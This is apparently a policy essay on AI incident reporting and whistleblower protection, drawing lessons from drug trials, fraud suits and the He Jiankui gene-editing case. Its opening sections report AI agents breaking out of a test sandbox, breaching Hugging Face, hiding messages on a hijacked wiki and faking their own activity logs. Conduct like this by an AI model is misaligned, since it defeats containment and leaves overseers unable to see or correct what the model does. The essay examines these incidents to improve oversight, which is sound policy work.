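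How quickly OpenAI acted depends on which date counts as discovery. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. But according to California's complaint, the company said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, it went public soon after it understood what had happened. However, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, eight weeks before the announcement. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a court applying it to a case like this would have to decide whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

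California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, so the question did not arise. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the attack probably fell outside the law. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the deception trigger. They go through its parts:

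1. **Deception.** The agents got around restrictions to obtain stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **The type of test.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. That seems too strong. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment.
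3. **Increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to meet. An attack that cost one company some money and data is a long way from mass casualties, although it did show that models could carry out such an attack on their own.

METR and Redwood Research published evidence on the first point in late August, more than two weeks after the state announced its conclusion. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law is that a company's duty to report depends on facts that often emerge only from an investigation, when the purpose of a report is to start one.

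New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, since the definition is the same.

European law is less clear. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Both are partly right, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-in methods and copied private data into a public dataset. An employee could reasonably have believed that OpenAI owed the AI Office a report about at least those agents.

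The victim of such an attack can have much clearer reporting duties than the company whose model caused it. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity rules require the organisations they cover to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These duties apply whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

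### The wiki and the disclosures that followed

The next case took much longer to become public. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it for two months to message one another. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 of the posts and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

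Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks. The company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it harmed an outsider, but saw the wiki as a research finding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The distinction is understandable, but it meant that the company's first guess about how to classify an event decided whether outsiders heard about it.

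OpenAI later filed a report about the wiki incident with the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires. It is also uncertain which deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

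Within days of OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken out and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. SB 53 did not require those disclosures either, according to Mission Local. The timing suggests that one company's openness can prompt others to search their records, or at least to publish what they have already found, but it does not show how many incidents remain unpublished.

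On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company also introduced a new internal process for flagging safety problems. Because the framework is voluntary, it gives employees less protection than a legal duty would. Someone who reveals that OpenAI left out an incident may be reporting a broken promise rather than a breach of law.

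### Triggers that staff can recognise

Most biomedical reporting duties start with something a person can see, such as a missing vial or a patient in intensive care, and a specific person must act on it. In a drug trial, that person is the study doctor. Every select agent laboratory must appoint a government-approved "responsible official".

SB 53 places the duty on the developer as a whole. This seems to matter because, by OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. A study doctor must report a serious adverse event without waiting to work out what it means. If OpenAI's engineers had been under a similar duty to tell one named person whenever a model got around a restriction, that person might have connected the two observations before the attack.

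Biomedical reporting still depends on judgement, which sometimes fails. In 2001 a volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University developed a cough and shortness of breath after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium. The lead researcher did not promptly report this to the ethics review board. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, inhaled the same chemical soon afterwards and died of lung damage.

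Drug regulation makes it easier to check whether a reaction was "unexpected". A reaction is unexpected if it does not appear in the investigator's brochure, a document in which the company describes the drug's known risks to the doctors testing it. Arnold and Llerena want AI companies to report unexpected events too, along with signs of advanced biological or hacking ability and failures of safety or security. "Unexpected" would be a vague test in AI today. It would be much clearer if developers had to write down what they expected a model to do before each major test, and then report serious departures from those predictions.

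Legislators could also name events that need no forecast of catastrophe:

- a model leaves the computing environment to which its developer confined it;
- a model alters or deletes records of its own activity;
- a model uses passwords or other credentials that nobody gave it;
- someone steals a model's weights.

The AI tester could recognise her altered log in this list without estimating how many people the model might one day kill.

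OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means an incident would be reportable before any harm occurred. The proposal probably wouldn't cover the wiki case, because the agents exposed no secrets, and it wouldn't cover the case in the tester's log, because the model deceived only its own developer.

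### The risk of too many reports

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Officials have good reason to worry about volume. Between 2006 and 2014 the FDA's cancer drug office received an average of 17,686 urgent safety reports a year from drug trials. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak and colleagues, 2016) examined 160 such reports from 2015 and found that only 22 were useful to the agency.

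Companies sent so many reports because they could get into trouble for leaving one out and faced little risk from sending too many. Seriously ill cancer patients also suffer many medical crises that have nothing to do with the drug, and a single case rarely shows the cause. The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of reports. In a 2010 rule, it told companies to report a reaction only if there was evidence that the drug had caused it, and to analyse common events as a group. Many companies kept sending individual cases.

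The FDA's remedy gives the company more room to judge which events matter, and that is a problem for AI. In a drug trial, the agency has other sources of information, including inspections, detailed trial records and years of data on similar drugs. California has almost nothing comparable for AI, so if a company decides that an event does not need reporting, the state may never find out about it.

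AI regulators are far from having to handle as many reports as the FDA. Even if OpenAI had reported all of the roughly 80 incidents that California says the company acknowledged to investigators, one official could have read them in a week or two. But the number could rise quickly, because companies run millions of agent sessions and automated monitors might flag thousands of trivial rule-breaking attempts, such as a model trying to open a file it has no permission to read.

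Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make reporting less burdensome. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate report, and a brief notice could be enough until the company has dealt with the emergency. Companies could report the rest at regular intervals, grouping similar events together. Lawmakers could also assure companies that a report is not an admission of fault. FDA rules already say that a safety report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the reaction. The European Commission takes the same position on AI incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

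Regular reports would also help employees, if safety staff could read them. The tester could check whether the next quarterly list included her altered log. If it didn't, she could show an official the list and the log, and the official could see that the company had left something out without having to understand the model.

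## Protection from retaliation and payment for reports

An employee who has good evidence and knows whom to send it to still has to consider whether her employer will retaliate. Lawmakers can penalize employers for retaliating, or they can pay her enough to make the risk worth taking. American law does both for people who report fraud in medicine, while AI laws so far penalize retaliation but don't pay for reports.

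### What happened to people who reported

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies. They had filed qui tam suits under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. The 26 were 62% of the 42 whistleblowers the researchers found in 17 selected cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and early 2009. Twenty-two of them had worked for the company they sued.

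Eighteen of these 22 insiders complained to their superiors or through an internal procedure before turning to a lawsuit. Managers assured four that the conduct was legal and told 12 to drop the matter and do their jobs. Sixteen had noticed the problem after joining the company or moving to a new post, perhaps because newcomers see things their colleagues have got used to.

Eighteen of the 22 insiders (82%) said the company had put pressure on them, which included offers of promotion or money to keep quiet as well as retaliation. Five said they had lost their jobs, and five said the company had kept them from getting work elsewhere. At least eight suffered severe financial losses, and one had to sell two houses. When the cases were over, only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry. The four outsiders reported no such problems.

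All 26 received money. After tax and lawyers' fees, the awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. The cases took almost five years on average. Most of the 26 thought the award was small for what they had been through, although 22 still believed they had done something important.

None of the interviewees said that the reward had motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and the fear of taking the blame themselves. Lawyers who defend drug companies were unconvinced. Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) dismissed the study as policy advocacy presented as science. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that reported several drug makers and received $155.6 million from settlements in one month. Ven-a-Care is good evidence that money matters to some people who sue, but it was a business and had no job to lose.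 Kesselheim and colleagues also warned that people may give the motives that make them look best. Only six interviewees had set out to bring a qui tam suit, which lends some support to the group's account of its motives. The rest sued after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends urged them to.

Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker looked beyond medicine in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, which covers cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Where they give a range, the lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper figure also includes cases where the facts are unknown.

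- Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common kind (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%).
- At least 87% had a moral motive, but at least a third also held a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them.
- Only 13%, or four people, reported anonymously, and two of the four were later exposed.
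- Half of first reports went to someone outside the organisation. For last reports the share was over 80%.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that choosing well-known cases biases their sample. A case never becomes famous if a manager fixes the problem after one conversation, so the drift towards outside recipients is partly a product of the sample. People who stay anonymous seldom become famous either. The effect on the retaliation figure is harder to judge. A dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, which would push the figure up, but the sample also misses people whose employers frightened them into giving up, which would push it down.

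Kesselheim and colleagues' sample is similarly biased because it contains only cases that the government took up and that ended in payment. People who sued and lost probably fared worse. Neither study included interviews with colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, so neither can show directly what would have persuaded them to report it.

### Who has to prove what

In a typical retaliation case, both sides agree that the company dismissed the employee but disagree about why. The company knows its reasons and holds most of the documents, while the employee has to infer those reasons. The outcome therefore depends largely on how the law divides the burden of proof.

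| Law | What each side must prove | Where she can take her claim | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 (California) | She must show that her report contributed to the company's action. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | State court; the Labor Commissioner also takes section 1102.5 complaints | Damages, legal fees, a court order against the retaliation and, under section 1102.5, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
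| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | The same at the Labor Department; the bill does not state the burden for court | The Labor Department, then a federal jury if there is no decision within 180 days | Her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | She must show that she reported and then suffered harm. The employer must prove that it had a justified reason | National courts | Full compensation under national law, and interim relief |
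| False Claims Act | She must show that the employer acted because of her efforts to stop fraud | Federal court | Her job back, double back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees |
| Research misconduct rules (Part 93) | Nothing, because the rules give her no claim | Her own institution | No money, although the institution must take reasonable steps to protect her |

A contributing factor only has to be one reason among several. SB 53's employment provisions, which FindLaw reproduces, also let a covered employee ask for a court order before the case is decided. The judge must grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. For an AI lab employee with unvested equity, keeping her job during the case could be worth more than damages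 awarded several years later.

The $10,000 penalty comes from California's general whistleblower statute, Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), rather than from SB 53, and goes to the employee. Because it applies to violations "of this section", a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law might not be able to claim it. LawAI contrasts it with the $1 million limit for other breaches of SB 53 and doubts that it would deter a large developer. It is 0.002% of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue of a large developer. A lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. According to Advocate Magazine's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, employees who sue under the general statute can win punitive damages as well as compensation.

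Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception that could matter a great deal in AI. If an engineer gives the attorney general internal test results, her company could argue that it fired her for disclosing secrets and not for reporting a violation. The section of SB 53 for covered employees has no such exception. But section 1102.5 also protects an employee whose relative made the report. The statute does not require the two to share an employer, so it could also help couples who work for different AI companies.

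A Californian employee may also be unable to take her case to a jury, because many employers require staff to settle disputes in private arbitration. California passed a law against making arbitration a condition of employment, but according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, a court order prevents the state from enforcing it against agreements that federal arbitration law covers. She can complain to the commissioner instead, normally within a year. Section 98.6 presumes retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of certain protected activities, which appear to include reports under section 1102.5.

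Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is now relying on both sections. In a case filed in June, he alleges unlawful retaliation and wrongful termination (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, 2026). Kim says xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. No court has yet tested these allegations. For the section 1102.5 claim, he will need to show that he had reasonable cause to think he was reporting a breach of law, not just a flaw in the product.

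The non-waiver clause in Senator Grassley's bill would remove the arbitration problem, but the text published by the U.S. Senate has two other gaps, each of which Congress could fix with one sentence. First, the bill uses the Labor Department's procedure for airline workers, which allows only 90 days to complain. The bill allows up to six years to sue in federal court, but only if the worker first complained to the department. Someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose the chance to do either. Second, the bill takes its burden of proof from the airline procedure but applies it only to complaints at the department.

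On paper, the EU directive favours the employee most. If she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. The False Claims Act protects contractors and agents as well as employees, but only against treatment "because of" their efforts to stop fraud (U.S. Code, *Civil Actions for False Claims*, 2016). Many courts read this as requiring the employee to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not spoken up.

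The coordinator in the drug trial could use the False Claims Act as well as section 4712 if she had tried to stop the hospital from charging the government for falsified research.

Even with a favourable burden of proof, a whistleblower's case can take many years. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned Trevor Murray, a bank analyst who lost his job in 2012 after complaining that colleagues had pressed him to slant his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove the bank meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove this, only that his complaint had contributed to his dismissal. In 2025, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of a phrase in the judge's instructions to the jury, which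 left Murray without a final award thirteen years after his dismissal.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, in early 2026 shows why motive is hard to prove. In October 2025, Sam Altman had announced an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Beiermeister opposed it and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, raised concerns about child safety.

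OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, after she took a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relates both sides' accounts from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone.

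The known facts fit both accounts. A company could use a colleague's complaint as a pretext to remove a critic, but an executive who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to adult mode, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI had treated other managers after similar complaints. Only the company has all of this information, and the colleague's privacy is a respectable reason not to publish it.

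If Beiermeister sued under California law, she would first have to show that she had made a protected report. Her opposition to adult mode would qualify only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a law, perhaps one that protects children. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophe would not help her, because sexual content is not among the risks it lists. If she showed that she had made a protected report and that it had contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. A court could then examine the dates and the emails, which outsiders cannot do. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also dispute the company's reasons, and outsiders have the same difficulty judging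 their cases.

Lawmakers could not solve the problem by making critics nearly impossible to dismiss, because if the complaint against Beiermeister was true, her colleague deserved protection too. A company could make its reasons for dismissing someone who had recently raised a safety concern more credible by asking a person outside the management chain to review the decision. The reviewer should see the evidence before the dismissal, when a mistake is still easy to correct.

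### How a qui tam suit works

The remedies above can at best put an employee back where she was before she reported. A qui tam suit can leave her better off. It works like this:

1. The whistleblower, nearly always with a lawyer, files a complaint in federal court and gives the government her evidence. The complaint is sealed, so the defendant does not hear of it yet.
2. The Justice Department investigates. It has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case but can ask for more time, and investigations often last for years. Some of the people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed secretly recorded meetings with colleagues during this stage.
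3. If the department joins, it leads the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone, although such suits rarely recover much.
4. A defendant that loses must pay up to three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. Most successful cases end in a settlement for less.
5. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money if the government joined and 25–30% if it did not.

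In 2013, Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory analyst at Duke University, brought one of the largest suits over research. He alleged that a technician had falsified data on mouse lungs and that Duke had used the data in applications and reports for 30 federal grants. The government declined to join the suit, and Duke settled in March 2019 for $112.5 million.

Thomas received 30%, the most the Act allows:

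- $112.5 million × 0.30 = $33.75 million for Thomas
- $112.5 million − $33.75 million = $78.75 million for the government

If the government had joined the case, his share would have been between $16.9 million (15%) and $28.1 million (25%). He received a larger percentage because he risked spending six years on the case and winning nothing.

A more recent case involved Sholto David, a biologist in Wales with no inside knowledge, who searches published papers for images that researchers have copied or altered. In January 2024 he wrote a blog post about papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, and the institute soon moved to retract or correct several dozen. He also filed a qui tam suit, because the National Institutes of Health had paid for some of the research. In December 2025 the institute agreed to pay $15 million, of which David received 17.5%, or about $2.6 million.

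David could do this from home because scientific papers are public. Under *Title 31, §3730* (PolicyRisk), courts must generally dismiss a suit about allegations that are already public, unless the person who sues was their original source. An outsider would have trouble doing the same with an AI company's safety tests, because companies publish only summaries of many tests. AI regulators would therefore depend much more on employees, who have more to lose than David did.

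These cases also show that the False Claims Act adds the possibility of payment to the rules on research misconduct. Under Part 93, the coordinator could help prove that the trial's doctor falsified his records and receive nothing. The Act could pay her for the same evidence if the government had funded the research. But the Act is about money, so it would pay her little or nothing for reporting a danger that had cost the government nothing.

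### What an AI reward could be based on

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* recommends one modeled on the SEC's, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their information. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share in AI unless fines are very large, because AI employees may be giving up exceptionally well-paid careers. They would not let the reward exceed the fine, because a company and an employee could then break the law together, pay the fine and split the difference.

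A percentage needs a sum of money to apply to, and many AI dangers produce none. There are several candidates.

**Government contracts.** An AI company that lies to a federal agency about a model's safety in order to get paid may violate the False Claims Act, so an employee could bring a qui tam suit without any new law. She would have to show that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, and her award would depend on the size of the contract, not on the danger. If a hazardous model brought in only $2 million from the government, even a full triple recovery would yield $6 million, of which she might receive $1 million. The future of these suits also became less certain in 2024, when a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring them. The ruling contradicted earlier decisions by several appeals courts, and the case went to appeal.

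**Fines under AI laws.** SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A reward of 10–30% of that would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. The SEC's programme would pay nothing, because it covers only sanctions above $1 million. European fines could fund larger rewards. Under the AI Act, a company with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, and even 1% of that would be €6 million. But the EU directive does not provide for rewards, and no fine can be imposed anywhere for a danger that broke no law.

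The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give 10–30% of the fines collected to people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips. Chip smuggling is one of the easier cases for such rewards because it is clearly illegal and the penalties can be high. The bill would not help a safety tester whose concerns don't involve smuggling.

Car safety offers a closer precedent because it involves reports of danger rather than of money stolen from the government. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American regulators that the company was not properly addressing engines that could fail. In 2021 they awarded him more than $24 million, 30% of the penalties Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid. His report led to a payment because Congress had already required carmakers to recall defective vehicles promptly and set large fines for delay.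 If AI companies had a similar duty to restrict a model once they knew of a serious flaw, a regulator could fine them for delay and share the fine with the employee who revealed it.

A government could also pay fixed awards from a public fund, perhaps one financed by a levy on AI companies. Officials would struggle to decide when someone had earned an award for preventing a disaster, because they cannot prove that it would have happened without the report. Paying for facts that officials can check would be more practical. In the case of the tester whose model altered its own log, an investigator could confirm that the log was false and that the company had not reported it, without estimating how many lives were at stake.

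### Arguments for and against rewards

The best argument for rewards is that people seem to respond to them. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam suits are therefore possible, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* also cites a review of laboratory experiments, which found that payment makes people more likely to report wrongdoing.

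Rewards also pay for lawyers. A lawyer who expects a share of a $30 million award can afford to work on a case for six years without charging the client. An employee with an ordinary retaliation claim may struggle to find a lawyer on those terms.

Critics often object that rewards attract weak claims. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, although two individuals sent more than 14,000 of the tips. The False Claims Act provides better evidence. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that increased whistleblowers' financial incentives in some parts of the United States. After the rulings, people in those areas filed more suits, but the government also joined a larger share of them and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra suits had been mostly worthless, those shares should have fallen.

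Rewards for AI tips might not screen out weak claims as well. A lawyer who takes a fraud case for a share of the proceeds has a strong reason to turn away weak cases, and can check invoices and grant applications before deciding. A prediction that a model is dangerous is much harder to check, so an AI office would need its own technical staff to sort the tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to penalties, because companies lose their reason to obey the law only if they expect punishment either way. They are right about compliance, but an office that spends months sorting false tips may not reach a true one until after the model's release.

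Employers also fear that rewards will tempt employees to skip internal channels, but the record so far suggests otherwise. In Kesselheim and colleagues' study, 18 of the 22 insiders complained internally first even though a reward was available. Those complaints made it easy to suspect some of them of being whistleblowers once the investigation began, even though the court had sealed their names. Rules can also encourage internal reports. If an employee reports to her company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her report as if she had made it on the earlier date.

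Timing is a more serious problem. If the award depends on the size of the fraud, an employee gains by letting it grow. In a billing case this costs the government money, but in an AI case the model might be released while the employee waits. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, and an AI programme would need a stricter version of that rule. An employee may also file too early, with incomplete evidence, when only the first person to file can claim a reward, as is generally true of qui tam suits.

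The objection that payment weakens moral motives is harder to settle. Someone who would have reported a danger out of conscience may be less inclined to if colleagues will assume she did it for the money. In survey experiments with American employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong. Other experiments have found no such effect. Beri and Baker describe the evidence as conflicting but conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks.

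This matters more in AI than in medical billing, because the people who have gone public about AI risk have mostly said they acted out of conscience. A company could more easily discredit them if they stood to gain millions. Jacob Coxon stressed that he had no financial interest in Anthropic's valuation, but a reward for reporting the company would have given him a financial interest in making the report. A small reward could be the worst choice, since it would invite the same suspicion without covering the loss of a career.

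Lawmakers could instead compensate employees for what they lose by reporting. Kesselheim and colleagues suggested temporary financial or medical support for whistleblowers who are out of work during a case, and the EU directive allows member states to offer financial help. An AI fund could pay for a lawyer at the start and replace part of an employee's salary for up to two years if she lost her job after a credible report. The money would not depend on a fine, so the fund could help someone who reported a danger that broke no law. Because payments would only offset losses, employees would have less incentive to exaggerate or to wait. The fund would probably persuade fewer people to come forward than a chance at $30 million would, and it would be of little use to senior staff unless it covered some of their lost equity.

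## Reporting across borders

Most whistleblower laws protect people who work in the country that passed them and who report to its officials. Someone who learns of a danger abroad may therefore have no legal protection and no obvious person to tell. Biomedicine had a well-known case of this in 2018, when a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

### Who knew about He Jiankui's experiment

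He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. The fathers had HIV, but a standard way of washing sperm already prevented them from passing it on, so the children faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit. They could also pass the changes on to their own children. A woman in the trial gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and the news became public the next month. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally (Chen, Ma and colleagues, *Making sense of it all*, 2021).

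*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. The table covers seven Americans who knew. It combines Cohen's account with the Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) and emails described in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019).

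| Who | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University | Attended a meeting in June 2017 at which couples discussed joining the trial | Encouraged the work and took part in it, by his own early account |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford University | Knew of the plan early, and of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged proper ethical review; congratulated He Jiankui on the pregnancy |
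| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Knew of the plan, and in late 2018 suspected a pregnancy | Spent many hours trying to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Heard in early 2018 that a hospital ethics board had approved the plan | Objected angrily, told him to consult senior Chinese colleagues and assumed he would stop |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts | Learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Objected, asked not to hear more, and advised one of his companies for eight more months |
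| Bill Efcavitch, biotechnology executive | Knew of the plan early, and of the pregnancy in April 2018 | Warned him about the risk to his career |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | Heard of the plan in August 2017 | Urged him to deal with the ethics, and approached possible investors |

Deem's role is disputed. His lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children. A 2022 update in Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a report by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this. Stanford cleared its three researchers after a review but did not publish the details.

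None of these accounts mentions anyone in the table alerting a regulator. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues point out in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020) that it was unclear whom these people should have approached. American regulators had no authority over a trial in Shenzhen, and no international body enforces rules on medical ethics. Chen and colleagues add that scientists tend to treat conversations about unpublished work as confidential. Kofler reports in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies* (2019) that some of those who knew said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended.

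These reasons explain a good deal, but Porteus could have contacted the hospital whose ethics board had supposedly approved the trial. The hospital later said that its board had never met to discuss the trial and that someone had probably forged the signatures. If so, one email asking it to confirm the approval might have exposed the trial before the twins' mother became pregnant. Porteus told the Associated Press that he "could have raised a hue and cry". Even a report in April, when Mello learned of the pregnancy, might have prevented a second pregnancy with an edited embryo, which was in its early stages by November.

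The trial became public when Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found a description of it in a Chinese clinical trial registry.

### Two proposals for an international channel

The US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society convened a commission on heritable gene editing, and its report, National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), called for an international mechanism to receive concerns. It would work like this:

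1. Anyone, in any country, could report a concern to one highly visible body.
2. That body would keep the reporter anonymous and inform the regulator in the country where the work was taking place.
3. The national regulator would investigate.
4. Details would become public only after an investigation, to protect people from false accusations.

The commission knew of no exact precedent but pointed to the World Anti-Doping Agency, which accepts reports about doping from anyone. The agency's history also shows a weakness in the design. In 2010 Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began telling the world agency that Russian officials were helping athletes dope. The world agency had no power to conduct its own investigations at the time, and forwarding his account to Moscow could have exposed him to the people he was accusing. He eventually took the story to a German journalist,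 whose documentary made it public in December 2014.

A body that can only forward reports depends on the government that receives them. Chinese authorities said they had not known about He Jiankui's trial, but the Harvard geneticist George Church told Cohen he found this inconceivable. If Church was right, a complaint forwarded to Beijing might have achieved nothing.

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee weeks after the news broke. *Human Genome Editing*, the committee's 2021 recommendations, proposed a confidential route for reporting illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe work. WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to the body best placed to investigate it or discipline those responsible, such as a regulator, ministry, scientific academy, journal, professional society or funder. The committee wanted support and protection for people who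 made reports but did not explain how WHO could protect them from their employers.

Funders and journals are also useful because they can act when a government will not. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two women in Israel and Italy in 1980 without his university's approval, and he faced sanctions at home, according to the Associated Press.

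Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021) reports that WHO's chief scientist said the agency could demand action from a country's authorities. But it cannot compel them to cooperate, as Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) explains. Public pressure sometimes works anyway. In 2019 WHO's director-general called on regulators everywhere to refuse permission for such gene editing experiments, and Russia's health ministry then announced that it would not approve one that a Russian researcher had planned.

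Neither channel seems to exist. In July 2021, WHO promised to convene the people who would develop its reporting route (UN News, *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all*, 2021). The overview on WHO's *Human genome editing* page lists a registry of trials, a governance framework and a policy statement among the committee's results, but no reporting channel. WHO was also supposed to start reviewing progress by July 2024. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026) found that WHO had published no review by the end of 2025.

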